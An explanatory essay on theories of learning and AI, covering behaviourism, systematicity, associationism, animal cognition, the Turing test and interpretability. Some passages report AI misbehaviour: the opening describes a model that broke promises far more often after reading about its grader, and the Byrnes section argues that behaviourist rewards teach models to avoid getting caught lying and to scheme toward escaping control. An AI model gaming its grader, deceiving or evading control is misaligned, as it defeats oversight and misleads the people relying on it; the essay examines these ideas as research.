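The two copies of the model in this experiment had the same history of rewards and differed only in what they had read, yet at the late stage one broke its promise almost ten times as often as the other. Like Tolman's rats, they had learned something without reward, and it later changed their behaviour. A follower of Skinner could count the documents as part of each copy's history, but would still need to explain why a statement about the grader affected a choice about a promise. The easiest explanation is that the model had beliefs about the grader and acted on them.

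### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Byrnes applies the term "behaviorist" to reward functions rather than to learners. He calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on a program's visible actions and the state of the world. He says in a footnote that he took the name from a caricature of the behaviourist psychologists. A game score qualifies, and so does the reward in RLHF, which is based only on the text the chatbot produces. A curiosity reward does not qualify, because it is given when a program encounters something it failed to predict and so depends on the program's expectations. Byrnes thinks the human drives behind morality and friendship do not qualify either, because they respond partly to what a person is thinking.

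He argues that behaviourist rewards will eventually produce programs that scheme, meaning that they act cooperatively while looking for chances to escape control. Trainers can punish a program only for the lies they notice, so over many trials "don't get caught lying" fits the rewards better than "don't lie". Setting traps would not solve this, he says, because a prisoner caught escaping several times still wants to escape, and will walk out if a riot leaves the front gate open.

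This argument requires a learner that can model its trainers and conceal its plans, which is very different from the learner behaviourists described. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that learn and plan as human brains do. He thinks RLHF is too weak to have this effect on today's chatbots, though he worries more about heavy training on checkable answers.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that training rewards only actions that produce results within a limited time, so a long plot to gain power would go unrewarded. Byrnes answered that people with foresight make plans much longer than any period over which they have been rewarded, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. The same commenter argued that AI systems that help to supervise training don't have to catch every lie, as long as the learner cannot exploit their mistakes systematically.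 This weakens Byrnes's case considerably, because a program that cannot predict which lies will succeed has less to gain from learning to tell them. Another commenter pointed out that a program might learn to fake whatever internal sign of sincerity a non-behaviourist reward is based on. Byrnes partly agrees, and says he has yet to work out when such rewards would do better.

### Experience against human text

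Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems should depend less on human writing, because a program that imitates people cannot discover what nobody knows, and because developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. They suggest that a model trained on the writing of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. It would have had to test its ideas against the world to do better. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that supplying human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how a machine can learn for itself.

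Silver and Sutton have a similar complaint about RLHF. An expert who rates a cake recipe does so before anyone has baked the cake, so a program can never get credit for a recipe that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which depend on what happens afterwards. The person who eats the cake could report how it tasted, or a fitness assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep. They also want agents to build models of the world and plan with them, which makes their ideal agent closer in this respect to Tolman's rats than to Thorndike's cats.

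Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This supports their view that learning from experience can go far beyond human examples, but AlphaProof still needed those examples to start. Mathematics also suits this method unusually well, because a computer can check a proof quickly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug would still need slow trials in the real world.

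Grounded rewards can also go wrong. A language tutor rewarded for a student's exam results might drill her on past papers until she can pass but still can't hold a conversation. Silver and Sutton propose letting the user's satisfaction adjust the reward during learning. If the student complains that she still can't order a meal in Madrid, the system would give less weight to exams. They compare this to people changing the targets they set one another when they see someone gaming them, and admit that it cannot guarantee good behaviour. The remedy also depends on the student noticing the problem, and a program rewarded for her satisfaction could get more reward by keeping her from noticing it.

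## Cognition as association or as symbol processing

Training a network, whether on text or by reward, changes its weights a little at a time. Connectionism, which models thought with such networks, attracted many researchers in the 1980s, but its critics doubted that small changes to connections could add up to thinking. The best-known case against it was *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the psychologist who had defended the claim that thinking is literally computation.

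Fodor and Pylyshyn regarded connectionism as a more powerful form of associationism. In both, the strength of a link depends on how often the things it connects have occurred together. They granted that hidden units let a network detect more abstract patterns than older theories allowed, but they still described its learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling". Someone who hears that John went to the shop and Mary went to the shop can conclude that Mary went to the shop. In a symbolic program, the conclusion is part of the premise, and a single rule extracts it from any sentence of the form "P and Q". They argued that a network would move from the premise to the conclusion only because the two had occurred together in its training.

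### The systematicity argument

A tourist with a phrase book can learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody knows their native language in this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn called the missing property systematicity, and they argued from it as follows:

1. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John".
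2. Understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, so anyone who can think the first thought can think the second.
3. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement.
4. The representations in a connectionist network do not have parts in this sense. A link between two units means that one sends activation to the other, not that one is a part of the other.
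5. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network, at least at the level that psychology describes.

The last step is compatible with the brain being made of neurons. A network could carry out the operations of a symbolic system, as the circuits in a computer carry out a program, but it would then explain how thinking is physically implemented rather than thinking itself.

A connectionist might answer the fourth step by giving the network a unit for each part of a thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that such a network can confuse two thoughts held at once with a different pair. If somebody thinks that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the active units stand for John and Bill as the ones who feel something, Mary and Sally as the ones they feel it about, and loving and hating. The same units would be active if the person thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. More specific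 units, such as one for "John as the lover of Mary", would remove the confusion, but the network would then need about as many units as there are sentences.

Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, explains the third step with an imaginary rival theory. Suppose that a man thinks with four symbols that have no parts:

| Symbol | Thought |
|---|---|
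| ◆ | John loves John |
| ♥ | John loves Mary |
| ♣ | Mary loves John |
| ♠ | Mary loves Mary |

If an injury destroyed ♥, he could no longer think that John loves Mary, but the theory gives no reason to expect him to lose ♣ too. If he instead has separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, and a way to combine them, he would lose both thoughts if he lost any of these. This assumption also explains why thoughts that come and go together are about the same people and the same relation.

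Some critics have called systematicity a myth because Fodor offered examples about John and Mary rather than experiments. Fodor replied that "just a little systematicity" is enough to cause trouble for his opponents, because their theories are compatible with none at all. His reply is reasonable, since the argument needs only a few ordinary sentences, whereas an older argument from Chomsky's linguistics assumed that people could in principle understand infinitely many.

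### Why symbols do not guarantee it either

Kenneth Aizawa, a philosopher at Rutgers University, accepted that connectionism fails to explain systematicity but argued in 1997 that symbolic theories fail too. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) retells his main example. A Turing machine has the symbols "John", "Mary", "Jane" and "loves". Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but it cannot write any of them with the names reversed. The meaning of each sentence depends on its parts, yet the machine can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John.

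Symbols with parts therefore make systematicity possible but do not ensure it. A symbolic theorist has to add that the mind runs a suitable program, just as a connectionist has to add that the network has suitable weights. Aizawa compared such additions to one that Ptolemy made in astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to assume separately that the motions of these planets were tied to the Sun's. In Copernicus's system, the observation followed from the fact that both planets orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does.

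Robert Hadley, whom Aizawa (2003) discusses in *The Systematicity of Inference*, noticed the same symmetry but drew the opposite conclusion, that both theories explain systematicity once they have their extra assumptions. Aizawa's standard is demanding, because few psychological explanations follow from the basic design of the mind alone. But the 1988 argument was supposed to show that symbols have an advantage, and they lose most of it whether Aizawa or Hadley is right. Both theories still need to explain how a mind or machine acquires a suitable program or suitable weights, which is a question about learning.

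### A modest associationism

In *The New Associationism* (June 2026), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues that recent AI gives associationism some support. He starts by observing that very different AI systems learn in nearly the same way. Each makes a prediction, compares it with a target and changes its weights slightly to reduce the error. The systems differ mainly in where they get the target.

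| Task | What the network receives | What it predicts | Where the target comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising cats | A photograph | "Cat" or "not cat" | A person's label |
| Using language | A passage of text | The next word | The text itself |
| Making pictures | A picture with random noise added | The noise | The program that added the noise |
| Playing chess | A position | How well the game will go | The network's later predictions and, in the end, the result |

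In the third case, a program might take a grey dot with a brightness of 100 and add 30 to it. The network receives 130 and is trained to predict that 30 of it is noise, which doesn't require anyone to label the data. Once it can do this well for whole pictures, it can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new picture remains. Rothschild thinks that accounts of deep learning give too much credit to faster chips and more data, and too little to the people who found ways to turn such different problems into prediction problems that networks could solve.

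He sees this as support for the old associationist ideas that learning is gradual and driven by error, as in Rescorla and Wagner's theory of conditioning, and that the same mechanism works across many domains. Other theories are also meant to apply to every domain. In a Bayesian theory, for example, a learner always weighs hypotheses against evidence, but a theorist usually has to supply different hypotheses for each domain. Gradient descent, the gradual reduction of error, doesn't require a theorist to supply them.

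Richard Sutton has objected that supervised learning does not happen in nature because "squirrels don't go to school". Rothschild agrees that nature supplies no labels, but he suggests that animals may make their own. If a brain predicts what it will see next, it can check the prediction against what it then sees. The dopamine recordings fit the idea that animals learn from errors in their own predictions.

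However, Rothschild uses "supervised learning" very broadly. His description fits a chess program that learns to predict results, but it fits less well the policy-gradient methods behind most chatbots, which learn from evaluation rather than correction. Andrew Barto has long insisted on this difference. A more careful claim would be that one way of adjusting weights, gradient descent, works across domains with several kinds of feedback.

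His argument about people is also conditional. If AI is a useful model of human learning, he says, it points towards associationism. It may not be, since language models train on far more text than any child hears, and nobody has found backpropagation in a brain. Even so, AI has removed an argument against associationism. As late as 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why connectionist models could not explain structured thinking, a position that working systems have since made very hard to hold.

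Rothschild qualifies his conclusion by distinguishing the slow learning that happens during training from what a trained model then does. When a language model solves a logic puzzle in twenty steps, its weights usually do not change, and the process looks more like reasoning than conditioning. Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed that a network trained on statistics would also have to think by statistical association. They could answer that a model that reasons well must have come to implement a symbolic system after all. That would save their view of thought, but it would also mean that associative learning can produce a symbolic system without anyone building one in.

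Rothschild also stresses that the learning rule works only inside a suitable architecture. Many image networks process every small patch of a picture in the same way, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. In a language model, attention lets the model use other words, even distant ones, when it processes each word. Classical associationists had nothing like either design. He therefore rejects the strong claim that simple associations account for most learning.

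A shared learning mechanism is compatible with inborn knowledge or biases. Developmental psychologists have found evidence that infants approach numbers, living agents and space in particular ways. An infant could be born expecting objects to persist and still learn about them by gradually correcting errors. AI's success undermines an old argument that much of our knowledge must be inborn because no theory of learning could explain it, but it cannot show how much is inborn.

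### Did AI inherit its limits from psychology?

Eponon and colleagues, at Mexico's National Polytechnic Institute, draw a much gloomier lesson from the same history. They argue that AI systems struggle to recombine familiar parts in new ways because each main approach to AI inherited a weakness from a theory of learning. They discuss behaviourism, cognitivism (their name for the psychology of internal representations) and constructivism, the view that learners actively build new knowledge on what they already know.

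| Theory of learning | Approach to AI that Eponon and colleagues derive from it | Weakness they say it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Reinforcement learning | It leaves out the internal structure of knowledge. |
| Cognitivism | Deep learning | Its internal representations are hard to inspect. |
| Constructivism | Training on gradually harder material, and reuse of knowledge from one task in another | It does not say how learners build new knowledge from old. |

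They support these lines of descent mostly by listing similarities. For instance, behaviourists explained habits by repeated conditioning, and a reinforcement learning program learns a policy by repeated interaction. But similarity is weak evidence of descent. The Widrow-Hoff and Rescorla-Wagner learning rules are nearly identical, yet neither pair of researchers seems to have taken the rule from the other.

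The case for descent from behaviourism is strongest for reinforcement learning, since Sutton and Barto read the animal experiments. Yet their programs avoided behaviourism's weakness of neglecting internal representations. They stored predictions of reward, and Sutton's Dyna even built a model of its surroundings.

It is harder to argue that deep learning descends from cognitivism. The psychology of the 1950s that treated thinking as information processing grew up alongside symbolic AI, and Fodor and Pylyshyn defended it by attacking neural networks. Neural networks owe more to Hebb, Rosenblatt and calculus. Deep learning took words such as "memory" and "attention" from psychology, but this does not show that it took the theories too. A large network is hard to inspect because training spreads what it learns over billions of weights, and this would be true whatever psychologists had thought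 about the mind.

The resemblance to constructivism is so general that it is weak evidence of influence. Any sensible teacher starts with easy material, and engineers could do the same without having read Jean Piaget. Chris Watkins, the only researcher in this history known to have tried to turn Piaget's theories into programs, gave up and later devised Q-learning from other sources.

Aizawa's argument, on which Eponon and colleagues rely, creates a further difficulty for them. Networks and symbolic systems have quite different origins. If neither guarantees systematicity, then its absence cannot be a special legacy of behaviourism or of any other theory of learning.

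### Old benchmarks and a new proof

The weakness could exist even if Eponon and colleagues are wrong about where it came from. They cite several tests on which AI systems failed to recombine what they knew. In one of these, SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, a network learns to turn commands into actions. It practises "walk twice", "run twice" and many other combinations, but sees the verb "jump" only by itself. A child who knew what "jump" and "twice" meant would have no trouble with "jump twice", but Lake and Baroni's networks got almost none of the new combinations with "jump" right.

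Later systems did much better. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues, in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a language model 14 worked examples and had it break each SCAN command into simpler ones. It got at least 99 per cent right, compared with 16 per cent with an ordinary step-by-step reasoning prompt. Eponon and colleagues also mention the "persistent difficulty" of ARC, a set of puzzles François Chollet published in 2019. The solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Chollet had announced in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7 per cent of a hidden set of these puzzles within a cost limit, and 87.5 per cent with much more computing. The organisers have since issued harder versions.

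A third test, from 2024, joined two primary-school arithmetic problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. Arian Hosseini and colleagues found that many language models did worse on these pairs than their scores on the separate problems would predict. The gap was larger for smaller and cheaper models, and for models specialised in mathematics. This counts against Eponon and colleagues' claim that such failures "are not failures of scale", since the effect of a flaw in the basic design should not shrink as models of the same design become more capable.

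The most striking evidence came eight months after their paper. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's language model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No one had written such a proof before, so Claude could not have copied it from its training data. A proof is also a strict test of recombination, because it has to fit known definitions and theorems together in a new order, and a single step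 that confuses "every A is a B" with "every B is an A" makes the whole proof fail.

This refutes the idea that systems of this kind can only reproduce what they have seen or fill the gaps between examples. It also makes it very hard to argue that connectionist learning is too weak for structured reasoning. But it does not refute Aizawa, who argued only that such an architecture does not guarantee systematicity, since a model can prove a great theorem and still fail on a reworded puzzle. Lean also accepts a correct proof no matter how many attempts failed first, so the result is weak evidence of how reliably the model reasons from one step to the next.

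Eponon and colleagues could also reply that these systems had help. They classify step-by-step prompting, document retrieval and training on human feedback as additions like Ptolemy's, which repair the results without repairing the design. Zhou's prompt was one such addition. Claude had help from Lean, itself a strict symbolic system, and from Alpöge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. This reply has some force if the aim is to explain why thought is systematic, but much less as a criticism of a machine. An extra assumption can make an astronomical theory less convincing, but a component that makes a machine work is part of the machine. Human mathematicians also use paper and have colleagues check their proofs.

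Eponon and colleagues propose ReSynth, which would separate a program's reasoning, purpose and memory. The reasoning part would break its input into rules, then generate every arrangement those rules allow. Systematicity would then follow from the design, but only if the program found the right rules, which is most of the difficulty. They have not yet reported a working version. Their case also rests on the assumption, which they call "an empirical bet", that future problems will demand this kind of open-ended recombination.

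### Pigeons, apes and the associative learning paradox

AI's successes have also led some psychologists to reconsider what animals can learn by association. They often go back to the 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland rewarded pigeons for pecking at photographs with people in them. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) recalled that the birds had learned "rapidly and well" and could sort pictures they had not seen before. Pigeons in later experiments learned to tell cubist paintings from impressionist ones, according to the review *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*, and benign from malignant breast tissue.

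Edward Wasserman, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, has looked for categories that no simple rule can describe. Wasserman, Kain and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Resolving the associative learning paradox by category learning in pigeons*, used discs with parallel lines that varied in width and tilt. Plotted on a chart by width and tilt, the discs formed two concentric rings. The researchers cut the rings into eight sections and divided these between two categories, so that neither width, tilt nor distance from the centre alone identified a disc's category. The pigeons pecked one of two buttons and got a pellet if they were right. According to the University of Iowa's *Using associative learning, in some ways a pigeon's peck can mirror high tech* (2023), four pigeons started at chance, about 50 per cent correct, and reached an average of 68 per cent.

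People tend to look for a rule, which hinders them in learning to sort striped discs. Crair reports that most of Wasserman's students eventually learned the task, but only after they gave up looking for a rule, and that they could not easily say what they had learned.

Because a high score alone does not show how the birds achieved it, Turner and Wasserman (2023), in *The pigeon as a machine*, changed the categories after pigeons had learned them. Some discs kept their old category, some switched to the other category, and some came from a part of the chart that the birds had not seen. An animal that discovered the new rule should have improved at the same fast rate on all three. The pigeons did well from the start on the discs that kept their category, began near chance on the unfamiliar ones, and began well below chance on the switched ones. They then improved gradually. This is what one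 would expect if each bird had linked regions of the chart to buttons and had to change those links piece by piece.

Turner and Wasserman matched these results with a model that does nothing but correct its associations after errors and extend what it learns about one disc to similar discs. The match is good evidence that pigeons do not need rules for such tasks. But the model starts with each disc's width and tilt already measured. Like older theories of conditioning, it leaves out perception, so it cannot explain how a pigeon recognises a person in a photograph.

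There is some evidence that errors also drive the learning of more natural categories. The review *Mechanisms of object recognition* describes a version of Kamin's blocking experiment in which pigeons first had to give different responses to objects of the same kind, which forced them to learn each picture individually. The researchers then removed half of the pictures so that the rest formed true categories. A pigeon that already knew every answer would make no errors, so it should learn little about what the members of a category had in common. The review counts the results of such experiments as direct evidence for error-driven learning.

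The biologist Johan Lind (2018) named this wider puzzle the "associative learning paradox" in *What can associative learning do for planning?*. AI researchers celebrate associative learning for beating people at chess and Go, while many who study animals dismiss it as too simple to explain the clever things apes and ravens do.

He tested the point on experiments that seemed to show planning. In one, orangutans and bonobos learned to use a tube to get food from an apparatus. Later they could see the apparatus but not reach it, and had to choose between the tube and three useless objects. They then waited in another room for either one or fourteen hours before they could use what they had chosen. The researchers concluded that apes that picked the tube more often than chance were planning ahead.

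Lind's model needs no picture of the future. It stores a value v for taking an action in a situation, and a value w for the situation itself:

$$ \Delta v = \alpha_v (u' + w' - v) \qquad \Delta w = \alpha_w (u' + w' - w) $$

Here u′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, such as food, w′ is its learned value, and the two α's are learning rates. Both formulas are temporal-difference learning without discounting. Suppose practice has given the apparatus a learned value of 0.8, and the learning rate is 0.5. If an ape takes the tube and next meets the apparatus, the value of taking the tube rises from 0 to 0.4, even though the ape has not yet eaten anything. The tube becomes attractive because taking it has led to the apparatus before. Lind's simulations reproduced the main patterns in the ape study and in a similar one with ravens, and he concluded that nobody can rule out associative learning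 as a complete explanation of either.

That conclusion is suitably cautious, because the simulations show only what could have happened. They also leave out a difficult part of the problem, since Lind's sequence for the apes goes directly from taking the tube to meeting the apparatus and so treats a fourteen-hour wait as a single step. A real ape would have to connect the two events despite everything that happened in between.

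Similar disputes continue. Crair describes a study in which researchers said that crows used "true statistical inference" rather than simple association. Another group of psychologists then showed that a basic reinforcement learning model could produce the same behaviour. Such replies are useful because researchers should rule out the simpler explanation before crediting an animal with a more elaborate ability.

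The paradox is weaker than it seems. Wasserman said that a chess program uses "the same system or an equivalent system" to a pigeon's, but AlphaZero also searched ahead through possible moves and trained a deep network on millions of games. Its success shows what error correction can do with that design and that much training, so it doesn't show that an ape's brain could achieve as much with the same rule.

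*Sequences and animal intelligence* (2025), also from Lind's field, reports a limit that bears directly on systematicity. Animals remember the order of stimuli poorly, and the demands of keeping track of order can grow exponentially. Ten sounds can form 100 ordered pairs and 1,000 ordered triples, so an animal that had to learn about each sequence separately would need a great deal of experience. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" differ only in word order. Engineers give a language model information about the position of every word before it learns anything. If animals lack a reliable record of this kind, they could learn by much the same rule as a language model and still never tell those two sentences apart.

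## Judging a mind by its behaviour

Lind and the researchers he criticised agree about what the apes did with the tube but disagree about what went on inside the apes, and watching the apes choose cannot settle that disagreement. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing a similar question about machines, whether they can think, with one that an experiment could answer.

### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts from a guessing game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Asked about his hair, the man might reply that his longest strands are about nine inches long. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He wanted this question to replace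 "Can machines think?", which he feared would turn into an opinion poll about how people use the word "think".

Turing treated passing the imitation game as sufficient for intelligence but not as necessary. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said that asking whether a machine could pass was not the same as asking whether it thinks, but was close enough for the purpose. This is nearer to a proposal about evidence than to a definition of intelligence. Some readers have taken the game as a definition, which is a stronger claim than Turing needed. If it were one, nobody could sensibly ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether an intelligent machine had failed for some irrelevant reason. In the same way, if "temperature" meant whatever one particular thermometer showed, that thermometer could never be faulty.

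Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once and then say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, they picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it 36 per cent of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s program that turns key words into stock questions, 23 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, 21 per cent.

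GPT-4o can do far more than ELIZA, so these scores can't be measuring ability. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, but if they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have picked it about half the time. They evidently noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Bergen said that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

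### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block complained in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that human judges make the Turing test unreliable in both directions. They may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, and they may credit a mindless one with intelligence. The program ELIZA illustrates the second error. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA would find "father" and "everybody" in its list of key words, select "father" because it ranked higher, and ask what else came to mind about the father. Its inventor's secretary knew it was a program but still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

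Block therefore offered behaviourists a better definition, which did not depend on a judge. On this definition, intelligence, or at least the conversational kind, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, in his view, no intelligence.

Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one side's replies all make sense. To make the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence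 of one of them. It can go on like this for an hour, whatever the interrogator types. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He used the term psychologism for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block rejected the objection that every machine gets its intelligence from its programmers. He argued that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, whereas any pun his machine made would be one a programmer had already thought of. He compared his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He did not require an intelligent machine to work as people do. He would call Martians intelligent if they wrote for our journals and we enjoyed their films, even if their minds worked quite differently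 from ours. He claimed only that some processes, such as looking up stored replies, don't count as intelligent.

### The size of the table

Block worked out how much his machine would have to store. George Miller had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposed that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, which gives

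$$ (10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500} $$

possible conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. With one conversation stored on each atom, the machine would run out of atoms at the sixth sentence, when the number of conversations reaches 10⁹⁰.

Block also described a smaller machine that stores a branching tree, with just one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. The number of branches then depends only on what the interrogator could say in 50 sentences, but it is still 10⁷⁵⁰. Even if the interrogator had only ten possible remarks at each turn, the tree would need 10⁵⁰ branches, about the number of atoms in the Earth.

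In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this difficulty to defend Turing. He calculated how much information space and time can hold and how quickly it can travel. In a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, he reported that, by this calculation, a machine that had memorised its replies could keep up a conversation for a few seconds at most.

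Block had anticipated the objection and answered that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because the behaviourists he was attacking made a claim about what "intelligence" means, and a definition fails if it has one imaginable counterexample. This is a good answer, but it supports only his attack on the definition. Someone who treats conversation as evidence can accept everything Block says about meaning and still conclude, from an hour of sensible replies, that a machine is not looking them up.

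Newell and Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avoid an explosive search through possibilities. A behaviourist could add this requirement to the definition of intelligence to exclude the machine, but Block pointed out that this would concede his main point, because it puts a condition on the internal process. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, holds that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Its conversation would have gaps, such as this morning's news, though Block thought the programmers could have it play a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years.

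Many mindless methods remain even if the lookup table is excluded. Block suggested that a modest number of stored conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as an ordinary person, since people get bored, misread questions and ramble. He may have been too optimistic about the tricks, but for actual machines this combination is a more realistic worry than the table.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

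AI researchers mostly measure progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that they score by the answers. Unlike the Turing test, a benchmark doesn't test whether a machine seems human, but both judge the machine's replies regardless of how it produced them. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, compare two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They also cite robot controllers that can only switch a motor fully on or fully off. These score as well as conventional controllers in simulation, but could damage a real robot.

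Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability a test is meant to measure, from performance, what someone does on the test. Performance can exceed competence, as when a student has memorised the answer sheet, or fall short of it, as when a student can't read the small print.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found both kinds of gap in one experiment. They used 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of Chollet's coloured-grid test, ARC. The solver has to work out a rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to state their rules as well as produce the grids, then judged by hand whether each rule used the idea the puzzle's designers intended.

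In one puzzle the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. The models received the grids as text, with an arbitrary number for each colour. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. For a row coded 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5, but for a row coded 5, 2, 8, the intended rule gives 2 and Claude's still gives 5.

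When o3 was given the puzzles as text and could use programming tools, it got 75.6 per cent of the grids right, slightly more than the 73 per cent for people. About 27 per cent of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. When given the same puzzles as pictures, o3 got only 29.2 per cent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of them. Gemini, also given pictures, got 5.8 per cent of the grids right and stated the intended rule for 23.5 per cent. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, so a model could state the intended rule and still fail the puzzle because of how the test presented it.

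The comparison with people is imperfect. People saw pictures, and might also have taken numerical shortcuts if they had received text. The researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave with right answers, and had no rules for their wrong answers. An unintended rule isn't necessarily bad, since a machine may find a real pattern that no person would look for. But the gap between the rules each model stated and the grids it drew doesn't depend on the comparison with people.

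Beger and colleagues asked models to state the rule but did not examine the models' internal workings. Their method resembles that of Newell and Simon, who asked students to think aloud, and it raises the same doubt about whether the words describe the process. In over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked, the grid followed from the stated rule, so the rules are reasonable but indirect evidence of what the model computed.

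### Looking inside

Psychologists who shifted their focus from behaviour to internal representations in the 1950s and 1960s had to infer those representations from what people said and did, but AI researchers can inspect a network directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which studies pairs of inputs and outputs and treats the model as a black box, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines the weights and the activity of the units. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what a model represents and which procedures it runs, so *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) likens it to psychology's shift from behaviour to internal representations.

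The likeness is fair, though the difficulty is now different. A researcher can read every number in an open network and still not know what the numbers represent. As *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out, a network's layers and attention heads do not correspond neatly to psychological concepts such as working memory.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) give an unusually clear example of internal evidence changing how we interpret behaviour. They gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, some premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It followed in half of the 1,200 trials. In the other half, they had changed the conclusion's meaning with a single edit, such as adding a "not", so that it no longer followed. The model answered yes every time. Anyone judging by its answers alone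 would have concluded that it couldn't tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

The researchers then trained a probe to separate the valid conclusions from the faulty ones. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the activity of a network's units. They trained it on 29 of 30 argument patterns and tested it on the remaining one, so it could not succeed by matching a pattern from its training. Given one valid and one faulty conclusion, the probe ranked the valid one higher about 96 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

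Most of this information even reached the model's output. Before a model answers, it computes a score for each possible word. The gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" was larger for a valid conclusion than for a faulty one about 89 per cent of the time, but "yes" always scored higher. If the gap were 4 for a valid conclusion and 2 for a faulty one, for example, the model would answer "yes" to both. When the researchers counted an answer as "yes" only if the gap exceeded about 2.9, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent.

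The model therefore had much more relevant information than its answers showed. It is less clear how much of this information concerned logic. A probe of the model's activity without the premises still ranked about 82 per cent of pairs correctly, so many faulty conclusions must have looked implausible by themselves. The best evidence for logic comes from faulty conclusions that kept the same words but swapped who did what. On these, the probe scored about 92 per cent with the premises and 59 per cent without them. However, a probe shows only that information is present, and the researchers did not test whether altering the activity changed the answers. Their models were also small, and in the largest, with 8 billion weights, the probe had almost no advantage over the output scores.

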